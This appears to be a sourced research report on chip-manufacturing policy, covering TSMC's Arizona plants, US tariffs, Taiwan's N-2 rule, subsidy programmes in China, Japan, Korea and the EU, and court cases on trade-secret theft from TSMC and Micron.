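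Quality seems to be less of a problem than speed. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* reports yields comparable to those in Taiwan. The city is not a neutral source, but Chen reports that the factory now contributes to TSMC's profits, which would be difficult with poor yields. But the chips cost more. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in July 2025 that her company would pay between 5% and 20% more for chips from Arizona. TSMC has told investors that its factories abroad will lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later.

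The plants still leave a gap in packaging for AI processors. Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell processors from Phoenix in October 2025, but TSMC has no packaging plant in operation there. The dies therefore have to be shipped across the Pacific, mainly to Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to memory that comes mostly from South Korea. If Taiwan were blockaded, the Phoenix factory could keep making AI dies, but nobody nearby could turn them into finished processors in large numbers.

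TSMC has two ways to close this gap. It is building its own packaging plants, which should open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). In June 2026 it also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company that is building a plant near Phoenix (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor, which plans to start production in early 2028. But TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan, where it is turning sugarcane fields around the small city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

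### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on what his proclamation calls "a very narrow category of semiconductors", as the law firm Thompson Hine reported. The tariff covers logic chips within certain bands of performance and memory bandwidth, so it applies to AI processors but not laptop chips. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exceptions, including research, start-ups, public-sector use and, most importantly, data centres in the United States.

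Almost nobody pays the tariff because data centres are exempt. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) found that importers paid almost no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computers they brought into the United States in the first half of 2026. At 25%, the duty would have been about $36 billion. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep the exemption, but had published nothing by late August.

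The tariff matters mostly as a threat. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In December, Trump spoke of rates of up to 300%, depending on the industry, for companies that don't build there (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

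Taiwan negotiated its chip tariff terms in advance, in an agreement of 15 January 2026. A Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once it is finished. For a plant planned for 20,000 wafers a month, the allowance would be 50,000 wafers a month at first and 30,000 later. The drop gives companies a reason to start another plant when one is complete. But the allowance has little value while the existing tariff exempts most chips.

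In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The US Department of Commerce describes the guarantees as additional Taiwanese investment, but they commit the government only to cover lenders' losses if borrowers default, so it may end up spending only a small part of that sum. The combined $500 billion is therefore not all planned spending, and it overlaps with TSMC's pledges.

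The agreement also capped the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. A month later the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump had used in such negotiations, and in March the US Trade Representative opened investigations into manufacturing overcapacity that could lead to new tariffs. USTR (2026) names 16 economies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union as well as China. People familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that the new duties would not raise overall rates above those agreed in trade deals (*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026).

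### Taiwan's N-2 rule

Taiwan's government wants the newest processes to stay on the island. Under a principle officials call N-2, a company may use abroad only processes at least two generations older than the newest in Taiwan. Until late 2025 they spoke of N-1, a gap of one generation. The change came while the US government was pressing Taiwan to move more production abroad.

The legal basis is the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which Taiwan's legislature amended in 2025. Companies need approval before making certain large or sensitive investments abroad, and the government can refuse on national security grounds. The statute does not specify a number of generations. Officials apply the N-2 test when they review a project, so a later government could loosen it without a new law. A company that invests without approval faces a fine of up to NT$1 million (about $30,000), or up to ten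 times that if it fails to correct the breach. These fines are too small to deter TSMC, so the rule's force comes from the government's power to refuse investments and its influence as a shareholder.

Whether TSMC's plans satisfy the rule depends on how generations are counted. TSMC began making 2 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to make 3 nm chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027. The gap will be one generation if 2 nm is still the newest by then, or two if A16 is in production and counts as a separate generation. If N refers to the newest process in development, A14 widens the gap further.

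A14 will be a harder test. AMD says it plans to use that process in Arizona, according to GeekRadar, but TSMC has given no date for it there. TSMC plans to start A14 production in 2028, and under N-2 the process could not move to Arizona until Taiwan had two newer generations. At the usual pace of one generation every two or three years, that would be well into the 2030s.

Politicians in Taiwan disagree about whether TSMC is leaving. When TSMC announced an extra $100 billion of US investment in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou of the opposition Kuomintang accused the government of selling TSMC to win favour with Trump. Others in the opposition warned that Taiwan's industry would hollow out. President Lai Ching-te's government replied that TSMC was expanding to serve its customers and would keep its research and newest processes in Taiwan. When Lutnick said in January 2026 that he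 wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's lead negotiator, called this impossible.

Each side in this dispute can cite a forecast that supports its position. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the island to have 85% of the combined Taiwanese and American capacity for 5 nm and finer processes in 2030, and 80% in 2036. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and finer. The two forecasts are compatible because the ministry's includes the many 5 nm and 3 nm factories already in Taiwan. TSMC's forecast gives a better idea of where future AI processors will be made. The company still plans to build more than twice as many factories in Taiwan as abroad, so most of the growth will probably stay on the island.

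### China's funds and purchasing guidance

China's main instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. The government and state-owned investors set up the first fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with 204 billion and a third in 2024 with 344 billion, or about $47 billion. These figures are registered capital, which shareholders commit to pay in and the funds invest over many years. The third fund is roughly equal to what TSMC invested in 2025 alone, about $41 billion. Local governments, state banks and tax breaks add much more, but nobody outside the government has a full account of it.

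American officials regard this support as unfair. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative concluded that China had used "massive and persistent" state support to dominate the industry (Taipei Times, 2025). The resulting tariff on Chinese chips is 0% until June 2027, when it will rise to a rate not yet announced. Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026) notes that this tariff is in addition to an existing 50% tariff.

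In October 2025, the Communist Party's leadership issued recommendations for China's current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several core technologies, with integrated circuits first on the list. The plan sets priorities for ministries, provinces and state banks, which fund them from their own budgets. It includes no budget for chips and no target for a particular process.

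Beijing also creates customers for Chinese chips. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told large internet companies to stop buying an Nvidia processor made for the Chinese market. Two months later, news agencies reported that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Some provinces cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese processors, which need more power for the same work. The government has not published most of these instructions, so what is known about them comes from people who spoke to reporters, and officials can relax them without announcing a change.

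Such guidance helps Huawei and SMIC in a way that subsidies cannot. A foundry improves its yield by running many wafers, and guaranteed orders pay for those wafers even when a foreign chip would be better. But Chinese AI developers must then work with slower processors or look for computing power elsewhere. According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 almost a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The United States moved against both in November 2026, which leaves Chinese companies more dependent on domestic supply than Beijing's guidance alone had made them.

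### Japan, South Korea and the European Union

Japan is funding both TSMC's factories and a competitor. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto opened with up to ¥476 billion in subsidies and has made older chips, between 12 and 28 nm, since late 2024. Its customers include Sony and Japan's car industry. The government promised up to ¥732 billion for a second plant, where TSMC originally planned to make 6 nm chips. In February 2026 Wei told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that the plant would make 3 nm chips instead, which would give Japan a source of logic dies for AI.

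Japan's government is backing a competitor to TSMC called Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese firms founded in 2022. Rapidus had no process of its own and took 2 nm technology from IBM, whose engineers train its staff. It showed working 2 nm transistors at its plant in Hokkaido in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. By late 2025 the government was planning total support of about ¥2.9 trillion, or $19 billion. To become profitable, Rapidus still has to show good yields and win large customers, in a country whose companies last led in logic chips decades ago.

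South Korea already has Samsung and SK Hynix, and mostly helps them build at home. It raised the tax credit for large chipmakers to 20% in 2025, and both companies are building huge factory complexes near Yongin, south of Seoul. The United States, however, is pressing them to build there. Lee reports that the US Trade Representative has proposed extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products, citing the two companies' share of more than 70% of the world DRAM market. DRAM is the usual working memory of computers. SK Hynix began building a $4 billion plant in Indiana in August 2026 to package high-bandwidth memory, but mass production will not start until the second half of 2029.

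The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Its €43 billion combines EU money, national subsidies and private investment. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that the target was out of reach, citing the Commission's forecast of 11.7%. Intel cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had set aside about €10 billion. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with three European partners and €5 billion in German aid, and plans to start production there in 2027. The plant will make 12 to 28 nm chips for cars and industry, so it will not add to Europe's supply of AI processors.

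### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership of friendly countries that covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and chipmaking machines to data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with the United States. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the following months. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but took part in the first meeting only as a guest, as did the European Union. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended but did not sign the declaration.

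The declaration mentions trusted suppliers, joint projects and protection against unfair competition, but it does not oblige any member to spend money, build a factory or share chips in a crisis. Its clearest use may be in minerals. According to The Straits Times, China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips and in military equipment, and in 2025 its export controls helped force Washington to back down in a trade dispute. On 24 November 2026 Beijing extended its suspension of a ban on gallium exports to the United States. New mines and refineries in member countries would weaken the threat of such controls, but they take years to build.

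### Moving, keeping, replacing or sharing production

Critics of moving production to the United States object mainly to the cost. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, estimates that applying the 25% tariff to data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Companies would also cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity, according to the same analysis, which Stan summarises. The association's members would pay the tariff, so its estimate may be high. But until American factories can supply enough AI processors, a tariff does make the country's own data centres more expensive. Analysts quoted by Ma (2026) in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, add that tariffs alone will not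 reshape such an international industry. TSMC's construction in Arizona is a partial counterexample, but it has taken place under two presidents, with both subsidies and tariff threats, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed.

American efforts to hold back Chinese chip production can also conflict with efforts to attract factories to the United States. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to invest about $45 billion in two memory plants in New York State, more than the CHIPS Act's entire budget for factories. It planned to finance them partly from sales of chips made in the Chinese city of Dalian. Lee reports that SK Hynix could not get American licences to ship more equipment to Dalian, so Solidigm dropped the New York plants.

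Keeping production at home, as Taiwan does, is cheap and efficient because engineers, suppliers and packaging plants stay close together. It also preserves whatever protection the silicon shield offers, but it leaves production concentrated in Taiwan, which worries TSMC's customers. If plants abroad stay two generations behind Taiwan's, the newest AI processors would still be the first chips to become unavailable in a war, even after TSMC's Arizona plants are complete.

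Replacing foreign chipmakers with domestic ones offers the most independence but costs the most. China's programme has produced expensive failures, such as Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry that hired a former TSMC executive and many TSMC engineers but collapsed without making a commercial chip. In 2022 investigators also detained several managers of the Big Fund on suspicion of corruption. Supporters can argue that a government cut off from foreign suppliers has little choice, and that waste is tolerable if some of the companies succeed. Japan is not cut off, and critics there ask why the state should finance Rapidus when TSMC is willing to make 3 nm chips in Kumamoto.

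Sharing production among allies would spread the cost, since no country would have to master every stage. This approach depends on partners keeping their markets open to one another, but the United States is threatening several Pax Silica members with tariffs while competing with them for the same factories. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how quickly an ally can lose access to AI itself. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for any foreigner to use an American developer's two most advanced models. The company could not separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that full independence is feasible for only a few states, and they recommend that the rest negotiate guaranteed access and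 pool their resources by region.

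## What court cases and prosecutions establish about know-how transfer

Taiwan's N-2 rule controls where TSMC may build factories, but it can't stop an employee from copying a file. For that, Taiwan relies on the law of trade secrets, and TSMC has also gone to American courts. A trade secret is valuable business information that its owner takes care to keep secret, such as a process flow or an equipment recipe. The main cases, including two in which the alleged recipient was not Chinese, have ended in very different ways:

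| Case | Technology | Alleged recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC v. SMIC, 2003–2005 | Mainly the 180 nm process | SMIC | Settlement without admission |
| TSMC v. SMIC, 2006–2009 | 130 nm and finer | SMIC | Jury verdict against SMIC, then settlement |
| TSMC v. Liang Mong-song, 2011–2015 | TSMC's secrets in general | Samsung | Final court order |
| TSMC engineer, 2017 | 28 nm | Shanghai Huali | Accusation |
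| Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua, 2016–2024 | Memory chips | UMC and Jinhua | UMC convicted, Jinhua acquitted |
| Tokyo Electron, 2025–2026 | 2 nm | Tokyo Electron | Convictions, two of them upheld on appeal |
| Former TSMC manager, 2026 | 21 documents | A planned Chinese company | Charges |

### TSMC's first lawsuit against SMIC

SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, had run another Taiwanese foundry until TSMC took it over, according to InternetNews' *TSMC Accuses Chinese Rival of Pirating*. In December 2003 TSMC sued SMIC in a federal court in California, alleging patent infringement and theft of trade secrets. TSMC (2003) said that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and had asked some of them for TSMC's secrets. The theft claim depended on what those employees had brought with them, since hiring them was not itself theft.

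The best-known evidence is an email that prosecutors in Hsinchu seized. In it, a SMIC officer asked a woman who still worked at TSMC for six process flows, along with the process targets and types of equipment, explaining that "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation". A new foundry could have learned from these items how each process was built up and which machines to buy, but SMIC's engineers would still have had to work out the recipes for those machines. The email is good evidence that the officer asked for the information but doesn't prove that SMIC received it, although TSMC said that its later evidence did.

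TSMC filed this later evidence in March 2004, within days of SMIC's first share listings in New York and Hong Kong. It included sworn statements from former SMIC engineers. One estimated that SMIC had copied 90% of its 0.18-micron (180 nm) logic process from TSMC. Others said that SMIC staff referred to TSMC's technology by the code name "BKM1", short for "Best Known Method 1", to disguise where it came from. TSMC had also bought and examined a SMIC chip, and reported features strikingly similar to those of its own chips and unlike those of Chartered Semiconductor, the only company known to have licensed a 0.18-micron logic process to SMIC.

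No court tested any of this at trial. The 90% figure is one witness's estimate, and TSMC's summary does not explain how the witness arrived at it. "Best known method" is an ordinary term in chip factories for the recommended way to run a step, so the code name is suspicious only if the witnesses were right about its purpose. But the evidence includes an emailed request, engineers' testimony and a physical comparison, which together are stronger than any one of them would be alone.

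SMIC denied the allegations and asked the court to dismiss them. The Register's *SMIC accuses TSMC of ‘bullying tactics’* (2004) reported that SMIC accused TSMC of a "smear campaign" and "unfair and bullying tactics". In April 2004 the judge dismissed the trade secret claims, but only because they outweighed the patent claims and belonged in a state court. According to TSMC (2004), the ruling did not address whether the allegations were true. TSMC continued its legal action in the state courts, in Taiwan and before the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports.

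TSMC and SMIC settled at the end of January 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and each company licensed its patents to the other until December 2010. TSMC promised not to sue over a list of acts it had alleged, but according to TSMC (2005), the settlement "does not grant a license to use any of TSMC's trade secrets". The other terms are confidential.

SMIC's *Annual Report of Foreign Private Issuers* for 2009 notes that the company admitted no liability. It also shows that SMIC recorded its $175 million payment to TSMC entirely as the price of using TSMC's patents, and valued that use at $158 million in total. SMIC chose this treatment itself and had good reason to prefer it. Still, the $175 million does not measure the value of stolen know-how, because the patents were also worth something and the companies never published a split that both accepted.

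### The second lawsuit and the verdict of 2009

TSMC sued SMIC again in August 2006, this time in a California state court in Alameda County. It argued that SMIC had broken the settlement by keeping TSMC information and was using TSMC's secrets to make chips at 130 nm and finer. According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, the complaint said SMIC had copied documents "word for word", including their typing errors. Shared errors are strong evidence of copying, since people writing separately would rarely make the same ones. TSMC asked for more than $1 billion, roughly SMIC's revenue for 2009.

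SMIC again denied all the allegations and filed its own claims for breach of contract. SMIC (2006) said that it had fully complied with the settlement, and that TSMC had raised no complaint for over 17 months, until SMIC began to reach important business and technical milestones. In November 2006 it also sued TSMC in Beijing for unfair competition and "commercial defamation", demanding a public apology, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SMIC fires back with TSMC suit*. The Beijing court ruled for TSMC, a notable result for a Taiwanese company against a Chinese one, but the suit was about TSMC's conduct, so the ruling did not settle where SMIC's processes had come from. SMIC also argued that TSMC had tricked it into the 2005 settlement, which a California judge rejected in February 2009 (Coe 2009, *SMIC Not Defrauded In TSMC Deal Dispute*).

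The California court first assessed the evidence in September 2007, when it ruled on TSMC's request for an injunction before trial. The judge found that TSMC would likely prove a breach of the settlement. He also found a "significant probability" that SMIC still held TSMC information and was using it in its 130 nm and finer processes. He refused a full injunction because money could compensate TSMC for lost sales, while a mistaken ban would severely harm SMIC, a much smaller company. He ordered SMIC only to warn TSMC before disclosing certain items to its partners. This account relies on a summary by TSMC (2007), which had an interest in stressing the findings in its favour, but the summary also gives the judge's reasons for refusing the injunction.

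The trial began in September 2009, and the jury first decided only whether SMIC was liable. On 3 November it found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade secret claims, according to LexisNexis, which recorded the trial, and Liu (2009), in *TSMC Wins Case on Chinese Rival SMIC in U.S. Court*. SMIC confirmed the verdict in its annual report but did not give the count, and dated it 4 November, the date in Shanghai at the time. The jury was due to set damages next, and industry executives expected them to reach $1 billion to $3 billion, Liu reported. The companies settled on 9 November, before the jury could decide.

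This verdict is the strongest court finding that TSMC know-how reached a Chinese foundry. A jury heard witnesses from both sides and sided with TSMC on 61 of the 65 items. But TSMC's lawyers chose the items, juries give no reasons, and the 61 could be anything from the core of a process to a set of minor settings. California law also counts improper acquisition and disclosure as misappropriation, so SMIC may not have used all 61 in production.

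The estimate that SMIC copied 90% of TSMC's 180 nm process comes from the first lawsuit, and no jury ever ruled on it. Writers sometimes merge the two lawsuits and report the estimate as a jury's finding.

### The final settlement

SMIC agreed to pay TSMC another $200 million by the end of 2013, starting with $15 million immediately. In return, TSMC cancelled the roughly $40 million SMIC still owed under the 2005 settlement. SMIC had already paid $135 million under that agreement, so the two settlements cost it $335 million in cash, close to the $360 million it spent on research and development from 2007 through 2009.

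SMIC also promised TSMC 1,789,493,218 shares, about 8% of the company, and a warrant to buy 695,914,030 more at HK$1.30 each, which would have raised TSMC's stake to about 10%. TSMC got no seat on SMIC's board. Richard Chang left SMIC the same month, and David Wang, a former executive of the equipment maker Applied Materials, took over.

In describing the outcome, TSMC (2009) cited "full protection" of its trade secrets and a judgment in its favour that the parties had agreed to. SMIC (2009) said it "may continue to use the trade secrets and technology disputed" in California, as long as it kept them confidential. The two statements are compatible, because SMIC could keep using what it had but not pass it to others. The word "continue" suggests that SMIC was already using at least some of the disputed material, which the verdict alone does not establish.

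Under the agreement, SMIC would owe $44 million plus 5% of its foundry revenue from 90 nm and older processes for the next 20 years if it committed a serious breach and didn't fix it within 30 days of a warning. This gave TSMC a strong means of enforcement, but in practice TSMC did not get its know-how back. By 2009 SMIC's engineers had worked with the processes for years, and they would keep what they had learned even if SMIC returned or destroyed documents.

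SMIC continued to hire people with TSMC experience after the settlement. Its annual report lists three such senior managers. One of them, Zhou Mei Sheng, had led a TSMC department that worked on process control for chips finer than 90 nm, though nobody accused her of taking anything.

### Liang Mong-song and Samsung

Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC until 2009. He then taught at a South Korean university that Samsung supports, and in July 2011 became chief technology officer for research and development at Samsung's chip business. His agreement not to work for competitors had expired that February. TSMC sued him in Taiwan, asking the court to bar him from disclosing its trade secrets, from giving Samsung information about its research staff, and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

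Taiwan's intellectual property court granted the first two orders but refused the third, a work ban, because the non-compete period had ended. On appeal, a second panel granted the third as well, relying on Samsung's ties to the university. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in August 2015, when the ban had about four months left. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a note by a Taiwanese law firm, calls it the first Taiwanese ruling to bar a former executive from joining a competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired.

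The title of that note goes further than the court's orders. The orders prohibit Liang from certain acts, and Taiwanese law lets a court issue such orders where a leak is merely likely. They don't identify a secret that reached Samsung, convict Liang of a crime or award damages. The case concerned Samsung, a South Korean company, and Liang joined SMIC in 2017, two years after the ruling, so it does not prove that he took TSMC's secrets to China.

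### Taiwan's laws on trade secrets and core technologies

When Liang left TSMC, Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act allowed only civil claims. The legislature added criminal penalties in 2013. Stealing a trade secret can now bring up to five years in prison, or one to ten years if the thief intends to use it outside Taiwan, including in China.

In 2017 Taiwanese prosecutors accused a TSMC engineer of taking material on the 28 nm process to Shanghai Huali Microelectronics, a smaller Chinese foundry. Such documents would have suited Huali's equipment, since 28 nm chips don't need EUV. But the accusation does not establish that Huali asked for, received or used the material.

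A 2022 amendment to the National Security Act created a more serious offence covering "national core key technologies". The government decides which technologies qualify, and published a first list of 22 in December 2023. For chips, the list covers manufacturing processes at 14 nm and finer. Material on the 28 nm process would still fall under the Trade Secrets Act alone.

A person who obtains, copies, uses or discloses such a secret on behalf of a foreign state, China, Hong Kong, Macau or an organisation they control faces five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3 million). A person who does so without acting for anyone, but intends the secret for use abroad, faces three to ten years. In either case, unauthorised copying can be enough for a conviction, and prosecutors don't have to prove that a file left Taiwan or that a factory abroad used it. This makes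 the law more useful for prevention, but a conviction may establish only that somebody copied a secret on behalf of one of these bodies or intended it for use abroad.

Taiwan has separate rules for recruitment. Chinese companies need permission to do business there, and nobody may advertise mainland Chinese jobs in Taiwan without approval. The fine for an illegal advertisement is only NT$100,000 to NT$500,000, according to Huang in *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua*. *Taiwan’s MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (Cheng and Grimes, 2022) reports that in May 2022, within days of the new law's passage, investigators raided ten Chinese technology companies suspected of poaching staff. A company can break these hiring rules without receiving any secret documents, so such raids are poor evidence that know-how was stolen.

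### The 2 nm case and Tokyo Electron

The first convictions under the 2022 offence involved Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker that supplies TSMC. Fortune (2025) reported that Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people in the summer of 2025 over the suspected theft of TSMC's 2 nm technology. The central figure was Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

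Prosecutors said that Chen Li-ming persuaded former colleagues to give him confidential data on tests of etching machines for mass production. The group photographed documents containing important process parameters. Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron's machines qualify for TSMC's 2 nm production lines. They sought prison terms of 14 years for Chen and nine and seven years for two TSMC engineers, and all three pleaded guilty, according to TechNode (2025). Tokyo Electron dismissed its employee and said it had found no sign that the information had gone to anyone outside. Prosecutors later charged its subsidiary too, for failing to prevent the theft.

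In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sent four engineers to prison, including Chen Li-ming, who received ten years (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected his appeal and that of Chen Wei-chieh, another former TSMC employee, who received six years. It found no errors in the facts or the law (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). The case establishes that trade secrets were used as well as acquired, since the offences included both.

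Chang Chung-hsin (2026), a legal scholar who once supervised trade secret policy at Taiwan's intellectual property office, points out that politicians justified each of these laws by citing the danger from China. Yet the two best-known TSMC cases of 2025 involved a Japanese supplier and an American competitor. A supplier has an ordinary commercial reason to want a customer's process data, because its machines must work within that process. The supplier case shows that one cannot assume a theft from TSMC was for China's benefit. It also confirms that know-how can leak through equipment makers, several of which also sell to Chinese foundries, though the prosecutors did not allege that any of this material went to China.

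### The former manager charged in July 2026

On 20 July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors announced charges against a former TSMC deputy manager, whom they identified only by the surname Chen, under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act. They asked for seven years in prison. CNA's *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 檢方起訴求刑7年* (2026) describes the case as Taiwan's first involving an intended leak of core-technology secrets to China.

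Prosecutors allege that Chen copied 21 confidential documents and planned to set up a company in China with a partner, Ding Xiaohu. TechSoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* identifies Ding as a Chinese national born in Hong Kong. The company, CSMAC, was to analyse semiconductor materials. Such laboratories typically cut chips open and examine them under electron microscopes to find out why they failed, so CSMAC's staff could have learned from TSMC documents what a good result should look like. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, adds that Chen had a "Blue Ocean Plan" for recruiting staff from Taiwan, and that the case grew out of an inquiry into a suspected espionage network with links to China's military.

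These are only charges. Prosecutors place the events in 2023 and 2024, and they did not charge Ding, who has died. Chen was in custody when he was indicted, and Reuters could not reach him for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026). His lawyers could argue that the National Security Act did not cover anything he copied before December 2023, when the government published its list of core technologies.

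Even if a court accepts every allegation, the case would not show that a Chinese foundry gained anything. According to the same report, TSMC discovered the copying in an internal investigation and recovered all the copies. The alleged recipient was a company that Chen was helping to create, and the published accusations do not mention SMIC.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The best-documented plan to move stolen know-how to a Chinese chipmaker involved memory chips. In January 2016 Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company with no memory technology of its own, agreed to pay United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), Taiwan's second-largest foundry, $700 million to develop a process for making DRAM chips. UMC was to do the research in Taiwan and transfer the results to Jinhua. Taiwan's investment regulator approved the deal.

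UMC, a logic chipmaker with little experience of DRAM, had hired the former head of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the American memory maker, and he recruited two more Micron employees, Ho and Wang. According to Huang's account of the Taiwanese judgments, Wang copied Micron's secrets to a USB drive and his Google Drive between 16 and 23 April 2016. He resigned on 26 April, started at UMC two days later and used the files to help develop UMC's DRAM process. Few other cases give a court evidence of when the files were copied, the employee's move to a new company and the use of the files there.

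The Taiwanese courts still disagreed about how serious the matter was:

| | Taichung District Court, June 2020 | Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| UMC | Fine of NT$100 million | Fine of NT$20 million (final) |
| Ho | 5 years 6 months | 1 year |
| Wang | 4 years 6 months | 6 months |
| Rong, a third employee | 6 years 6 months | Acquitted |

In August 2022 the Supreme Court overturned the second set of rulings on the three men and sent their cases back to the lower court, where they were still pending in September 2023.

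US prosecutors charged UMC and Jinhua in 2018. UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, about a hundred times its final fine in Taiwan. Jinhua denied the charges and was tried without a jury. The judge acquitted it in February 2024 because the prosecution had not proved its case.

The results are consistent because the courts were judging different companies. Wang worked for UMC, and under Taiwanese law a company is liable for an employee's theft unless the company did its best to prevent it. To convict Jinhua, American prosecutors had to prove that Jinhua itself had knowingly taken part. The cases therefore established that theft occurred at the Taiwanese end of the project, but not that Jinhua knowingly participated.

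The acquittal came too late to help Jinhua. The US government had put the company on the Entity List in October 2018, days before announcing the charges, and American equipment suppliers stopped working with it. An export restriction requires no trial, so it can stop a factory long before a court decides whether its owner did anything wrong.

### What the cases leave out

Court records contain only the transfers that somebody detected. A company can log who opens, prints or copies a file, but not what an engineer remembers about why an etching step failed. In nearly all these cases, the crucial evidence was a document or a copy of one, so the cases probably understate the role of experience. They are also weak evidence of how common theft is, since a rise in prosecutions after 2022 could result from more theft, better monitoring at TSMC or a new law.

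The settlement of 9 November 2009 ended the trial between TSMC and SMIC before the jury could decide how much the secrets were worth. If the trial had continued, both companies would have had to argue about that value, and probably about how much development time the secrets had saved SMIC. Anyone judging what SMIC owed to TSMC and what it achieved itself would need to know the time saved. Proof that SMIC used the secrets would not be enough, since it might have solved the same problems a year or two later without help.

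The verdict also concerns old technology. SMIC was still developing its 45 nm process in 2009, and more than a decade passed before it made 7 nm chips. No court has ruled on where the 7 nm process came from. The 2009 agreement left TSMC free to sue over patents and over new events, and it is not known to have done so. The lack of a known lawsuit is weak evidence of SMIC's innocence, because SMIC's most advanced chips go mainly into Huawei products sold in China, where an American import ban would have no effect, and an American court could hardly force SMIC to hand over its process files.

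## What studies of engineers and learning show about how know-how moves

The California jury never estimated how much time SMIC had saved by using TSMC's secrets. Economists have studied the related question of how much a chipmaker's costs fall with its own experience and with that of other firms, but their data can't isolate what one engineer brings to a new employer. The evidence on that comes from recruitment figures, a few well-known careers, and a Chinese project to build an EUV machine with former ASML employees.

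### Learning by doing in memory chips

Learning by doing is the fall in a product's cost as its maker gains experience. In chipmaking, most of this fall comes from improvements in yield, the share of chips that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as many as 90% of chips can be faulty when a factory starts making a new product, and under 10% after practice. Economists usually state the learning rate as the percentage by which cost falls each time a company's total output to date doubles.

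Irwin and Klenow studied quarterly shipments of DRAM chips by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They had no figures for costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. Their model can be written as

cost = constant × E^b, where E = own output + s × other companies' output

Both outputs are running totals. The exponent b sets the speed of learning, and s is how much a company learns from a chip made by another company, relative to one of its own. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling, which corresponds to a b of −0.32, and s was about 0.3. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a competitor's making one. Foreign competitors' chips counted as much as domestic ones. Because the rest of the industry had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single company, a company learned more in total from others' production than from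 its own.

The 20% learning rate is more reliable than the 0.3 estimate of s. Irwin and Klenow note that the precise estimates of s rest on a simplification that, if wrong, would overstate learning from others. Their stricter method gave very imprecise values. Learning is also hard to separate from the passage of time. When they added a steady time trend, the average learning rate fell only to 18%, but the rate for one-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%.

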